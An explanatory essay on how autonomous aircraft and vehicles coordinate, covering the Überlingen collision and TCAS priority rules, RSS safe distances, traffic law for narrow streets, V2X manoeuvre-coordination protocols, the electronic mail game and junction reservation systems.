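On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had working collision-avoidance units (TCAS), which gave them opposite instructions, as designed. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what went wrong.

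The aircraft were approaching at right angles at 36,000 feet, and a single controller in Zurich was handling both. Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They had just begun descending when they received a TCAS instruction to climb. At the same moment, the Boeing's crew received a TCAS instruction to descend, and they did.

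The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued an advisory to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, then repeated his order. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on TCAS advice, but the controller did not take in the message because another aircraft was calling on a different frequency. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided at 34,890 feet.

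Either instruction would have worked alone. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Instead, both aircraft descended. The Tupolev was following a plan in which the Boeing stayed up, and the Boeing was following one in which the Tupolev climbed. This was an equilibrium mismatch between two conventions for choosing which aircraft descends, one run from the ground and the other from the cockpit.

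The crews had learned different priorities. The Boeing operator's training followed an American circular with clear instructions on how to respond to a resolution advisory. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, although its operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. International documents allowed pilots to use their best judgement and did not plainly state that they had to follow the advisory. According to the BFU, TCAS works only if all crews worldwide rely on it and comply with its advisories.

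The accident had other causes too. The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the visual collision alert on his screen was unavailable. Better staffing might have prevented the conflict, but once it arose, the crews needed to know which instruction took precedence.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey resolution advisories even against a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted that order of priority. The wording in an ICAO working paper requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The European rule, which Britain has kept as the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, is nearly identical and makes an exception when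 obeying would endanger the aircraft. The controller's instructions still bind the crew until an advisory arrives, as EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminded pilots who had started to manoeuvre early on their own. The conventions of obeying the controller and obeying the advisory now coexist because a further rule sets which takes priority.

Engineers also changed the software. In the last seconds before the Überlingen collision, one crew kept receiving advisories to climb harder and the other to descend harder, while both aircraft were descending. Version 7.1 of TCAS II can detect this situation and reverse the advisories. The standard was approved in 2008, but Europe didn't make it mandatory until 2015, an early sign of how hard it is to replace a rule that everyone has installed.

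Some crews still obeyed the wrong instruction. Learmount, a FlightGlobal journalist, described a later encounter in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 followed a controller's instruction to climb although TCAS had told him to descend. The other aircraft, an Airbus A319, was climbing as its own unit advised, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has also warned that crews may read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they believe they can see the other aircraft. An autonomous aircraft would not have this problem if its builder implemented the ranking correctly, but every builder would still have to use the same ranking.

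### Fitting new equipment to old

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, is now entering service. Its designers replaced much of the hand-written decision logic with tables computed in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move, so it may choose a different manoeuvre or moment to act than TCAS II would. But ICAO describes it as fully interoperable with TCAS II version 7.1, because it exchanges the same kind of restrictions with the other aircraft. Builders can change how a machine makes decisions without disrupting the machines it coordinates with, provided they preserve the rules that keep those decisions compatible.

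The European Commission (2025) now accepts either version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the variant for large aircraft, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. FlightGlobal called this the first major change in European collision-avoidance rules since 2015. The requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. Neither of the two drone variants, ACAS Xu for larger drones and ACAS sXu for small ones, had approval for European airspace as of April 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

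Coordination is harder for drones because some of their systems can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and because they may not carry the usual transponder. A shared standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards* (2020), deals with this by assigning systems the role of senior, junior or peer. Roughly, a junior system fits its manoeuvre around a senior one's, so the role largely settles which system gives way, as the address does between two TCAS units. A junior system must always be able to advise a horizontal manoeuvre, so that it still has an option when the senior aircraft has already chosen a vertical one. A senior system that gives only horizontal advice must still be able to calculate vertical manoeuvres, because otherwise it could not coordinate with TCAS.

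These roles work only if each aircraft can transmit its role to the other. An older transponder cannot signal that a system is junior, so EUROCAE bans using one with a junior system because the coordination rules would break down. It also considers a future system that receives signals without sending queries and coordinates through a new type of message. If such a system met an ACAS Xu unit that could not send those messages, it would not be allowed to issue any avoidance instruction, and the ACAS Xu unit would have to avoid the collision alone. Very small drones that stay near the ground are outside the standard's scope, and the main proposals for them involve sharing flight plans through a common service.

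### Safe distances on the road

The best-known fixed rules for driverless cars come from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, to give the industry a common mathematical standard for what counts as safe. Its basic rule sets the minimum distance a car must keep from the car ahead:

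*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

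Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and both builders assume the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The first builder uses a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 and a braking rate of 6, so its car must keep 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres back. The second builder uses a response time of one second, an acceleration of 3 and a braking rate of 4, so its car must keep about 63 metres back.

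Both cars follow RSS, and each is safe behind the other if its builder's assumptions are correct. However, the two cars can still classify the same lane change differently. If the first builder's car moves in 40 metres ahead of the second builder's, the gap is well above the safe distance calculated by the first car, but the second car's software classifies the move as a dangerous cut-in and has to slow down. The two companies would also disagree about blame, because RSS uses the safe distance to decide who acted improperly. The safety guarantee also fails if the front car can brake harder than the rear car's builder assumed. If the front car could brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the first builder's car would need a gap of 27 metres instead of 22.

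IEEE 2846, a 2022 technical standard, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users' behaviour that a builder's safety model must consider, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond. It does not prescribe the numbers, so two builders can both comply and still arrive at 22 and 63 metres.

Engineers can also check a rule such as RSS before cars use it on the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) translates the model into a form that the theorem prover KeYmaera X can handle, then proves that cars obeying it do not collide while travelling along a lane. The researchers then compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof, and used simulation to look for cases in which the code and the model disagreed. Testing alone cannot give the assurance of a proof, because testers can try only some of the possible speeds and distances.

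The proof concerns collisions, but the cars on the narrow street can get stuck without colliding. RSS has a similar distance formula for cars that face each other. With the two builders' numbers, it requires a gap of only about 3 metres between stationary cars, so two cars stopped 10 metres apart satisfy the rule for as long as they stay there.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. In this version, a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. Two cars may both be permitted to edge forward, but neither has to, and neither can infer from its own permission that the other will wait. Under RSS, a car should not insist on its right of way when another car wrongly takes it. This rule prevents crashes, but it gives a cautious car another reason to wait.

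RSS is still worth having because it could raise the average payoff for two independent tie-breakers on the narrow street from −1.25 to 1.25 by preventing crashes. But half of their meetings would still end in a standstill, and only a rule about who goes first can prevent that.

### Two cars that know each other's specifications

In *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles*, Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) tested on paper whether the problem would disappear if each builder published exactly what its car values. An assume-guarantee profile is a kind of contract that states what a car assumes about other road users and how it will behave as long as those assumptions hold. A group of cars is compatible if each car's guarantees fall within what all the others assume.

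In this scheme, a car ranks properties such as safety, obeying the law and avoiding deadlock, and chooses the action that does best on the highest-ranked ones. The proposed rules forbid any action that makes a collision inevitable. A car must obey traffic law unless doing so would lead to an inevitable collision, but it may break the law to get out of a deadlock safely. A car is to blame if it causes harm by violating its guarantee.

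They then considered two cars approaching each other, X and Y, with debris in Y's lane. Y can stay where it is or illegally cross into X's lane to pass the debris. X can keep its speed or accelerate. The numbers give each car's ranking of the outcomes, with X's first.

| | Y stays | Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| **X keeps its speed** | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **X accelerates** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria. Either X keeps its speed and Y passes, or X accelerates and Y stays. Both cars know each other's priorities and predict the same outcome for each action, but this does not determine which equilibrium to choose. If X accelerates because it expects Y to stay, and Y passes because it expects X to keep its speed, they crash.

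Phan-Minh and colleagues concluded that the easiest solutions were for the cars to communicate their actions or follow a common convention. They also noted that each car can avoid an accident by making its cautious choice. X then keeps its speed and Y stays, which is safe but not an equilibrium, since either car could have done better by changing its action. The delay here is short because X soon drives past and clears the lane, whereas on the narrow street two cautious cars block each other.

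### What traffic law says about a narrow street

Traffic law already has conventions for many such meetings. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires a driver whose way is obstructed to slow down and, if necessary, stop for oncoming traffic. Germany's traffic code requires anyone who pulls out around an obstacle or a stopped vehicle to let oncoming vehicles pass first. Texas law has a similar rule for drivers who cross the centre of the road to get around an obstruction. These rules work well when the obstacle is on one side, because both cars can detect whose side it is on.

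On steep roads, the Vienna Convention requires the driver going downhill to pull in for the one coming up. California requires the descending driver to yield and, if necessary, to back up to a place where the vehicles can pass. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to vehicles coming uphill whenever they can. California law therefore supports a builder whose cars let the uphill car go first over one whose cars rely on arrival order.

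The law does not settle every case. The street in Austin had vehicles parked on both sides, so on a level stretch both drivers would be going around an obstruction and each would have to yield to the other. The rule of priority to the right, common in Europe at junctions without signs, has a similar gap. If four cars arrive at a crossroads together, each has another car on its right and must wait for it. Human drivers resolve this with a wave or a nod.

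Rules written for driverless vehicles mostly leave the question to ordinary traffic law. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions of traffic, so it does not cover meetings on narrow streets. More recent UN work on automated driving in general calls for manufacturers to make a documented safety case for their systems and requires vehicles to follow local traffic rules. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require them to obey the traffic law of the country where they operate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally.

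Under Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself in a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping. It can then suggest manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who may approve one. The ground rules proposed by Phan-Minh and colleagues would instead let the car break the law on its own to escape a deadlock. If two cars in a deadlock followed these different principles, one would move while the other waited, which could help. If both followed the German approach, both would wait.

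### Waiting a random time

Devices with no natural order can use chance to decide which goes first. Wi-Fi radios that share a channel garble each other's signals if they transmit together, and the Wi-Fi standard prevents most of these collisions with random backoff. A radio with data to send listens until the channel has been quiet for a short period. It then picks a random whole number from 0 to 15 and counts down by one for each brief time slot in which the channel stays quiet. It transmits when the count reaches zero. If another radio transmits before then, it pauses its countdown and resumes when the channel is free.

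Two radios that start together collide only if they pick the same number, which happens one time in 16, or 6.25%. A radio that receives no acknowledgement treats its transmission as lost, doubles the range and picks again from 32 numbers. The chance of a second collision is one in 32, so both attempts fail one time in 512. The range keeps doubling after further collisions, up to a maximum of 1,024 numbers. Collisions are more likely with more radios, and when ten start together and pick from 16 numbers, the first transmission is a collision about 28% of the time.

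Identical cars that chose at random on the narrow street succeeded in only 32% of meetings, while two radios succeed on the first attempt about 94% of the time. Both methods use independent random choices and no identities. The radios do better because the one with the higher number detects the other starting to transmit before its own turn, so the random numbers create an order that both radios can observe.

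Two stationary cars could use the same method. Suppose each needs half a second to notice that the other has moved, and so counts in half-second slots. With 16 possible waiting times, the first car would move after an average of 2.4 seconds. In one meeting in 16, both would start together and have to brake and draw again. That would be acceptable for two cars with identical software at walking pace, but it would be a poor way to cross a junction at speed, where a collision would do far more harm than it does to a radio, which loses only a tiny fraction of a second.

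Random backoff is still a convention that every builder has to follow. If one radio picks from 8 numbers and another picks from 16, the first radio transmits first about 72% of the time, and the second about 22% of the time. The chance of a collision is 6.25%, the same as when both pick from 16, so the radio with the shorter range gains without causing more collisions between the two. Wi-Fi uses shorter ranges to give voice and video priority, and this works because the standard specifies which traffic may use them. A carmaker that wanted its cars to wait less than others could shorten their range in the same way.

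### Gaps in the rules and disagreements about facts

Critics of fixed rules point out that nobody can list every situation in advance, and that two machines applying the same rule will reach different answers if they see different facts. Both problems have occurred with real machines. The law does not cover the situation on the Austin street, and Talos went out of turn before the 2007 race even though its rule about arrival order was sound.

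Phan-Minh and colleagues give another example, in which two cars with the same kind of priorities approach a traffic light that has turned yellow. One wrongly predicts that the light will turn red very soon and concludes that both cars should slow down. The other correctly predicts that it will stay yellow long enough and concludes that both should continue. Both reason correctly from what they believe, but each assumes that the other has made the same prediction. One therefore slows while the other keeps moving, and in the model they collide.

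TCAS offers an answer to both criticisms. Its list of tests ends with one that always gives an answer, so it does not need a separate rule for every pattern of flight paths between two aircraft. If geometry and timing leave both aircraft with the same choice, TCAS compares their addresses to decide between them. A road rule could work the same way, for example by checking signs first, then whose side the obstacle is on, then the slope, and finally the vehicles' identification numbers. All builders would have to use the same tests in the same order, or the clash on the hill would return. Identification numbers would also break the circle of four cars at a crossroads, because one car would always have the lowest number.

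The final test also protects against disagreements about facts. Before the first advisories over Überlingen, the aircraft differed in altitude by only about 50 feet, and each reported its altitude in steps of 25 feet. TCAS directed the Boeing to descend because it appeared to be one or two steps lower. With such a small difference, two units could easily have calculated different answers for which aircraft was lower. The messages and the addresses would have caught that error because they allowed the two choices to be compared without relying on either unit's estimate of altitude.

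Cars can copy the list of tests more easily than they can ensure that both cars follow the same rule. A number plate could serve as an identification number where cars carry one at the front, but dirt, darkness or glare may stop one car from reading the other's. If that car skips to a different test and the other does not, the two are again following different rules. A number sent by radio would be more reliable, and the receiving car could confirm receipt.

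## The case for machines that tell each other their plans

A car that can transmit an identification number can also transmit what it is about to do. Many mismatches start when one machine predicts another's plan, so supporters of this approach want machines to send each other their plans instead. If Odin had broadcast its planned path in the 2007 race, Talos's software would not have had to predict whether Odin was going to stay stopped at the junction.

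Messages can also handle situations that no rule-writer foresaw. In the Austin standoff, if the Zoox really had no room to back up, it could have sent a message saying so and proposed that the Waymo use the space beside it. Builders would have to agree on how to describe a path, which is a smaller task than agreeing on what vehicles should do on every street.

A car on the narrow street also has good reason to do as it announced, because either order of passing is an equilibrium. As long as B acts on A's announcement, A gains nothing by doing the opposite.

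### What each kind of message settles

The usual classification of such messages is SAE International's J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which defines four classes of cooperation. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, first issued J3216 in 2020 and revised it in April 2025. The same four classes appear in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) from ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications.

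| Class | Example on the narrow street | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | A transmits its position and speed | Which car goes first |
| Intent-sharing | A transmits that it plans to go | What happens if B plans to go too |
| Agreement-seeking | A asks B to wait while A goes | Whether B accepts |
| Prescriptive | A police car instructs B to wait | Whether the sender has the authority |

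Status-sharing corrects the information cars act on. A radio message identifying Skynet as a vehicle might well have prevented its collision with Talos. But status-sharing cannot reconcile different tie-breaking rules, such as those of the two cars on the hill.

*Agreement-seeking cooperation*, an entry in Connected Automated Driving's European online glossary, summarizes intent-sharing as "What I plan to do" and agreement-seeking as "What I want you to do". Sharing intentions selects an equilibrium if only one car announces its plan, or if one announces first and the other adjusts. If both announce at once that they will go, the mismatch occurs in their radio messages instead of on the road.

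That is still progress, because clashing announcements do no damage. Suppose each car picks "go" or "yield" at random, announces it, and picks again whenever the two announcements match. Each round has an even chance of settling the order. At ten rounds a second, about one pair in a thousand would still be undecided after one second, and the cars would average almost 2.5 each, compared with 0.4 when they choose at random without talking. But both builders have to use this procedure. A car that always announces "go" will always go first against a car that picks at random, and two cars that always announce "go" will never settle the order.

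A request for agreement assigns a role to each car, so an accepted request selects one equilibrium. ETSI's study relies on existing conventions to decide which car has to ask. Traffic law determines which car has precedence, and the other car must adapt or request help. If two cars have an equal right to enter a gap, the first to transmit its plan gets the gap.

A prescriptive message comes from a sender with special authority, such as the police or a road operator. ETSI compares it to a red light. In ETSI's scheme, the receiving car still checks the message and is responsible for accepting or refusing it.

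### One merge, message by message

SAE International's J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), covers the messages that vehicles exchange to agree on a manoeuvre. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) followed SAE's guidelines to build a detailed version for motorway lane changes and tested it in simulation.

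Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks the right lane of a motorway. Car M is in that lane and must merge into the middle lane, where car T is just behind the space M needs. *FORESEE* (2026), a related lane-change model, classifies such a move as "wanted but not possible" without coordination.

At least once a second, both cars broadcast their planned paths for the next few seconds. M's software predicts the traffic five seconds ahead and finds that T is in the way. It then checks that the lane change would not force either car to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, that neither is already coordinating with another car, and that there is enough time.

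M now sends a request every 100 milliseconds. The request contains identification numbers for both cars and for the manoeuvre, along with a start time and an intended finish time. If T accepts, it replies every 100 milliseconds. If T declines, it keeps broadcasting its own plan and must send the next broadcast within 100 milliseconds so that the refusal reaches M quickly. If M has received no acceptance after one second, it drops the request.

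Once M receives T's acceptance, it sends confirmations, and T starts to make room when the first one arrives. T brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holds the lower speed. Five seconds after it starts braking, T is 9 metres further back than it would otherwise have been. M changes lanes only when the gap is large enough and the move is safe. Both cars send messages throughout. When M has finished, it goes back to broadcasting its ordinary plan, which releases T.

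If the middle lane slows down in the meantime and M no longer benefits from the merge, M sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds. T gives up its planned braking and answers with its ordinary plan within 100 milliseconds. If neither completion nor cancellation ends the manoeuvre, a timeout ends it three seconds after the intended finish. The whole exchange can therefore last at most eight seconds.

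This version involves only two cars, but in ETSI's example of a closed lane, a car in the far lane could move into the same gap, so M would need that car's cooperation too. ETSI notes that negotiations among several road users may take several rounds of proposals and counter-proposals.

### Two protocols for one merge

ETSI's study describes another way to reach the same agreement. Each car continuously broadcasts the path it is following, and a car that needs help adds a second path it would like to follow. In the basic version, the other car accepts by changing its own broadcast path to make room. An extension adds explicit acceptances and refusals.

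A car that waits for an explicit acceptance could miss one given only as a changed path. The two organisations also describe the space differently. J3186 can define it as a box at a given position, a box between named vehicles, or a path, while ETSI's study uses only paths. ETSI said that later work would consider these differences.

Cars can also decode every message correctly and still differ on what counts as a conflict. ETSI gives the example of a car joining a motorway whose software accepts passing within one second of a collision, while the car already on the motorway requires a wider margin. The joining car's software detects no conflict, so it does not adapt. The study proposes a fallback that both cars must follow, usually slowing down. This reduces the danger but does not decide which car goes first, since two cars that slow down equally can remain side by side.

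Maps are another source of trouble. ETSI proposes describing paths by lane, for example as the second lane from the right, because this tolerates position errors better. The receiver then has to match the description to its own map, and a car with a map error like Talos's could place another car's path in the wrong lane. ETSI's format therefore includes the position of the path's end so the receiver can check the match.

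Neither protocol has a long record as a standard. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists SAE International's first edition of J3186, from March 2023, as current. ETSI's 2024 document is a preparatory study, and in 2026 Molina-Masegosa and colleagues still cited ETSI's specification as a draft. ETSI has also added planned paths as an optional part of the newer version of the basic status message that European cars can broadcast.

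### What simulations have found

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on the value of sharing plans. V2X is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, the roadside or a network. The researchers simulated a 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction, where four-fifths of the vehicles were cars and the rest trucks. They compared a car that predicted its neighbours' movements by assuming they would hold their speed with one that knew their plans almost exactly.

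| | Lane changes that succeeded | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15 vehicles per km per lane, predicted** | 57% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| **15 vehicles per km per lane, shared plans** | 85% | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| **25 vehicles per km per lane, predicted** | 41% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| **25 vehicles per km per lane, shared plans** | 79% | 6.2 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding attempts that would have failed. In the lighter traffic, shared plans cut failures by 77% but raised successes by only 7%. In the denser traffic, failures fell by 69% and successes rose by 22%.

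The comparison probably overstates the benefit of sharing plans. Assuming constant speed is a crude way to predict traffic, and modern driving software may do better. The researchers also computed the neighbours' future paths, for traffic up to 500 metres ahead, with the same model that moved the vehicles in the simulation, rather than having the cars read real plans from messages. Cars from two different builders would have less exact information about each other.

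Cancellation also helps. In 2026, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues simulated traffic at densities from 10 to 40 vehicles per kilometre per lane, with 20 runs of 200 seconds for each setting. Cancellation halved the average time cars spent in failed coordinations, and the number of successful ones rose because the cars were free sooner. Cancelling a merge is sometimes a mistake, since M's reason for changing lanes can disappear and return within seconds.

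Both sets of simulations tested whether better information helps cars that share a protocol and a driving model, not whether programs from rival companies would agree. J3186 lets each builder decide when to cancel a maneuver, so one company's cars might abandon a merge that another's would complete. ETSI reports that the French project PAC V2X validated its own message format on real hardware in several use cases, with roadside units sending advice to vehicles.

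### The electronic mail game

Even a successful exchange of messages doesn't create common knowledge. When T's acceptance arrives, M knows that T has agreed, but T does not know that M knows. M can confirm this to T, but then M does not know whether the confirmation arrived. Each further acknowledgement leaves the car that sent it with the same uncertainty.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that this remaining doubt can prevent coordination altogether. His argument applies to the two vehicles in the convoy. Suppose that half of all roads are dry and half wet, and that only vehicle A can measure the surface. On a dry road, the payoffs are the same as before: each vehicle gets 4 if both follow closely, 0 if it alone follows closely, and 3 if it keeps a long gap. On a wet road, a vehicle gets 0 for following closely, whatever the other vehicle does,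 and still gets 3 for keeping a long gap.

If the road is dry, A's radio sends B a message. B's radio automatically acknowledges it, A's radio acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, so the radios send 100 messages on average. Each vehicle then chooses its gap based only on how many messages its own radio sent and received.

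If B has received nothing, the chance that the road is dry and A's message failed is just under 1%, so B keeps the long gap.

Suppose A has sent its first message and received no reply. Either the message or B's acknowledgement failed to arrive. The first is slightly more likely, because B's radio could send an acknowledgement only if the message arrived. From A's point of view, there is a 49.75% chance that B received the message. If B did not receive it, B will keep the long gap. A follows closely only if the chance that B will do the same is above 75%, so A keeps the long gap too.

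Next, suppose that B has received and acknowledged A's first message but has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, there is a 49.75% chance that A received the acknowledgement. Because A keeps the long gap if it did not receive the acknowledgement, B keeps the long gap too. The same argument applies to every further message. Even after a hundred messages have arrived, both vehicles keep the long gap and get 3, although both know that the road is dry and that they could each get 4.

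The argument works because 49.75% is below the 75% confidence that following closely requires. If an agent needed to be only 40% sure of its partner, the argument would fail at the second step. It is therefore a problem for equilibria that are better for everyone but not risk-dominant.

Sending fewer messages solves the problem. If A sends one message and B's radio never replies, A can be 99% sure that B received it. Following closely then gives A an average of 3.96, which is better than 3, and B knows from the message that A will follow closely. Both following closely is now an equilibrium, but so is both keeping the long gap, so the protocol has to specify which one the message stands for. The last sender always has to act without knowing whether its message arrived, so if B sends a single acknowledgement, the reasoning is the same except that B has the 1% doubt.

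### Deadlines and safe defaults

Real protocols stop the exchange at a fixed time and give each car something safe to do if the exchange fails. In the merge, every message in the negotiation contains the same start time and intended finish time, so both cars can work out when to give up even if later messages fail. Repeating messages often makes failure less likely. If each message had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, ten in a row would fail once in ten billion attempts. In practice the failures are not independent, because a lorry that blocks one message can block the next nine.

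The safe defaults matter more. Suppose T accepts but none of M's confirmations arrive. T stops waiting when the second is over and does not brake. M acts as if they have an agreement, but it finds no gap and stays in its lane. If instead T has begun to make room and M's cancellations fail, T drives 2 metres per second slower than necessary until the timeout. In both cases the cars act on different assumptions about the agreement, and the result is a delay of a few seconds.

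Timeouts work only if the builders use the same ones. If T's builder allowed one second after the intended finish and M's builder allowed three, T could start closing the gap while M's software still treated it as reserved. M would then have to rely on its sensors to avoid a collision.

*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) distinguishes safety, which means that nothing bad happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. A deadline followed by a cautious default provides safety, but on the narrow street it can leave both cars waiting. The protocol therefore needs another step to decide which car goes first, such as comparing identification numbers or drawing random waiting times, and all builders have to include it.

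### False claims and early claims

In V2X systems, the sending radio digitally signs each message with a secret key, and a recognised authority issues a certificate for that key. A receiver can check that an authorised device signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Certificates can also list the sender's permissions, so an ordinary car cannot issue instructions as if it were a police car.

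A signed message can still be false. A certified car can transmit a wrong position because of a faulty sensor, or announce a plan it later abandons. ETSI therefore wants receivers to check whether messages are consistent and plausible, and to report misbehaviour. Cars can also check messages against their own sensors, as M does when it waits for the gap to open.

Privacy complicates this because V2X devices regularly change their identifiers to make cars harder to track. ETSI warns that changing identifiers during a manoeuvre could disrupt it. One suggestion is to let a car keep its identifier until the manoeuvre ends. Even then, a car that meets the same unreliable vehicle a week later will not recognise it, so its software cannot learn which vehicles' stated plans to trust less.

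Manufacturers have more to gain from exaggerating their cars' needs than from announcing false plans. ETSI's study suggests having cars attach a cost between −1 and 1 to each path. A cost of −1 marks the best path the car could hope for with everyone's help, and 1 marks the greatest sacrifice it would make for another car. ETSI expects different manufacturers to calculate different costs for the same path because there is no standard formula, so a car receiving these costs would struggle to tell exaggeration from an unusual formula.

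Suppose the car with the greater need goes first on the narrow street, and each car has the greater need half the time. Honest cars then average 2.5. If one builder's cars always claim the greatest possible need, they go first whenever they meet an honest car, so they get 3 and the honest car gets 2. If the second builder's cars do the same, every meeting is a tie and the claims are useless. Facts that both cars can check, such as the slope of the street or which side has the obstacle, don't have this weakness.

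Giving a gap to the first car that requests it has a similar flaw. It rewards builders for having their cars claim gaps early, before it is clear whether the cars will need them. A limit on how far ahead cars may claim space would help, as would a charge for unused claims, but either would have to apply to every builder.

### Lights and movements as signals

Cars can also announce plans without a radio. They already have turn signals, brake lights and horns, and researchers have tried eye-like displays and crosswalks projected onto the road. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, these newer signals will take a long time to become standard. Most of this research is about whether people can understand the signals. Signalling between two machines from different builders is harder in one respect, because neither will recognise a signal that its builder did not include.

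Camera software can learn to detect existing lights because their shapes and colours are fixed, but the same signal can mean different things. The article notes that flashed headlights can mean "I am yielding to you" or warn of a speed trap. A turn signal may announce a turn at the next junction, a turn into a nearer driveway, or parallel parking. If car A flashes its lights to let car B through, but B's software interprets the flash as a claim to go first, both cars wait.

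Cars can also signal through movement. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that a car rolling forward at a stop sign appears eager to go, while one that stops well behind the line shows it has noticed the other driver. An automated car could exaggerate such movements by pulling towards the kerb early or backing up a little before the other car has to decide. These signals are harder to fake than words because a car that backs up has already given up space.

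The other machine still has to notice the movement and interpret it as intended. Talos's software would have classed a car rolling gently forward as static, and two fleets may have learned different meanings for the same drift towards the kerb. Koopman suggested that self-driving cars might have to drive as typical people do, even where that is not the best way. If two companies both imitated local drivers, their cars would use the same movements to signal the same things without any agreement between the companies, although people's habits differ between cities and even between junctions.

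### Road users without radios

The most common objection to plan sharing is that most road users cannot take part. If a fraction *s* of vehicles have compatible radios and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles are equipped in a fraction *s*² of encounters. That is 4% of encounters when 20% of vehicles are equipped, and 25% when half are. Even with half equipped, a merge that needs three cooperating vehicles would be possible in only 12.5% of cases.

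The objection is weaker for robotaxis. A few companies operate them, so two robotaxis that meet could both have compatible radios long before most private cars do. Those companies could prevent many standoffs between their own vehicles without waiting for others to buy equipment.

Their cars would still share the road with everyone else. SAE International states that nothing in J3216 should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Messages may improve a car's driving, but the car must also drive safely without them.

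Connected vehicles and roadside equipment can report the presence of people who have no radio. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives the example of a crosswalk device that alerts nearby cars to an approaching pedestrian. Cyclists and pedestrians could also carry compatible devices. A roadside camera can report only a cyclist's position and speed, so vehicles have to guess what she plans to do unless she transmits her plan herself.

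She may also ride into a gap that two cars have just agreed to create. A human driver who notices that T has slowed down may do the same. T's acceptance commits only T, so M has to check that the space is still empty before moving into it.

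## The case for a shared coordinating service

T's agreement with M covers only those two cars. If ten vehicles request the same stretch of road, 45 pairs might each need an agreement, and some could contradict others. Supporters of a shared service want all ten to send their requests to one place, where software can check each against every claim it has already granted.

On the narrow street, such a service would supply the shared signal of a correlated equilibrium, as the coin flip did. A's builder needs to know only that B uses the same service and follows its answers, not which tie-breaker B's builder prefers, what B learned in training or how B's planner makes its first guess.

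The operator of a service can also change how the service chooses without updating the vehicles, whereas airlines had to install the corrected version of TCAS on every aircraft.

### Booking a path across a junction

The best-known design for roads is in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008). It replaces the traffic light with an intersection manager, a computer at the junction through which cars reserve a path across.

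An approaching car sends the junction manager a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and its intended direction. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path to find which tiles the car would cover at each moment, plus a safety margin. If another car has already booked any of those tiles for the same moment, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise it books them and sends a confirmation with the exit lane and the acceleration the car must follow. No car may enter without a confirmation.

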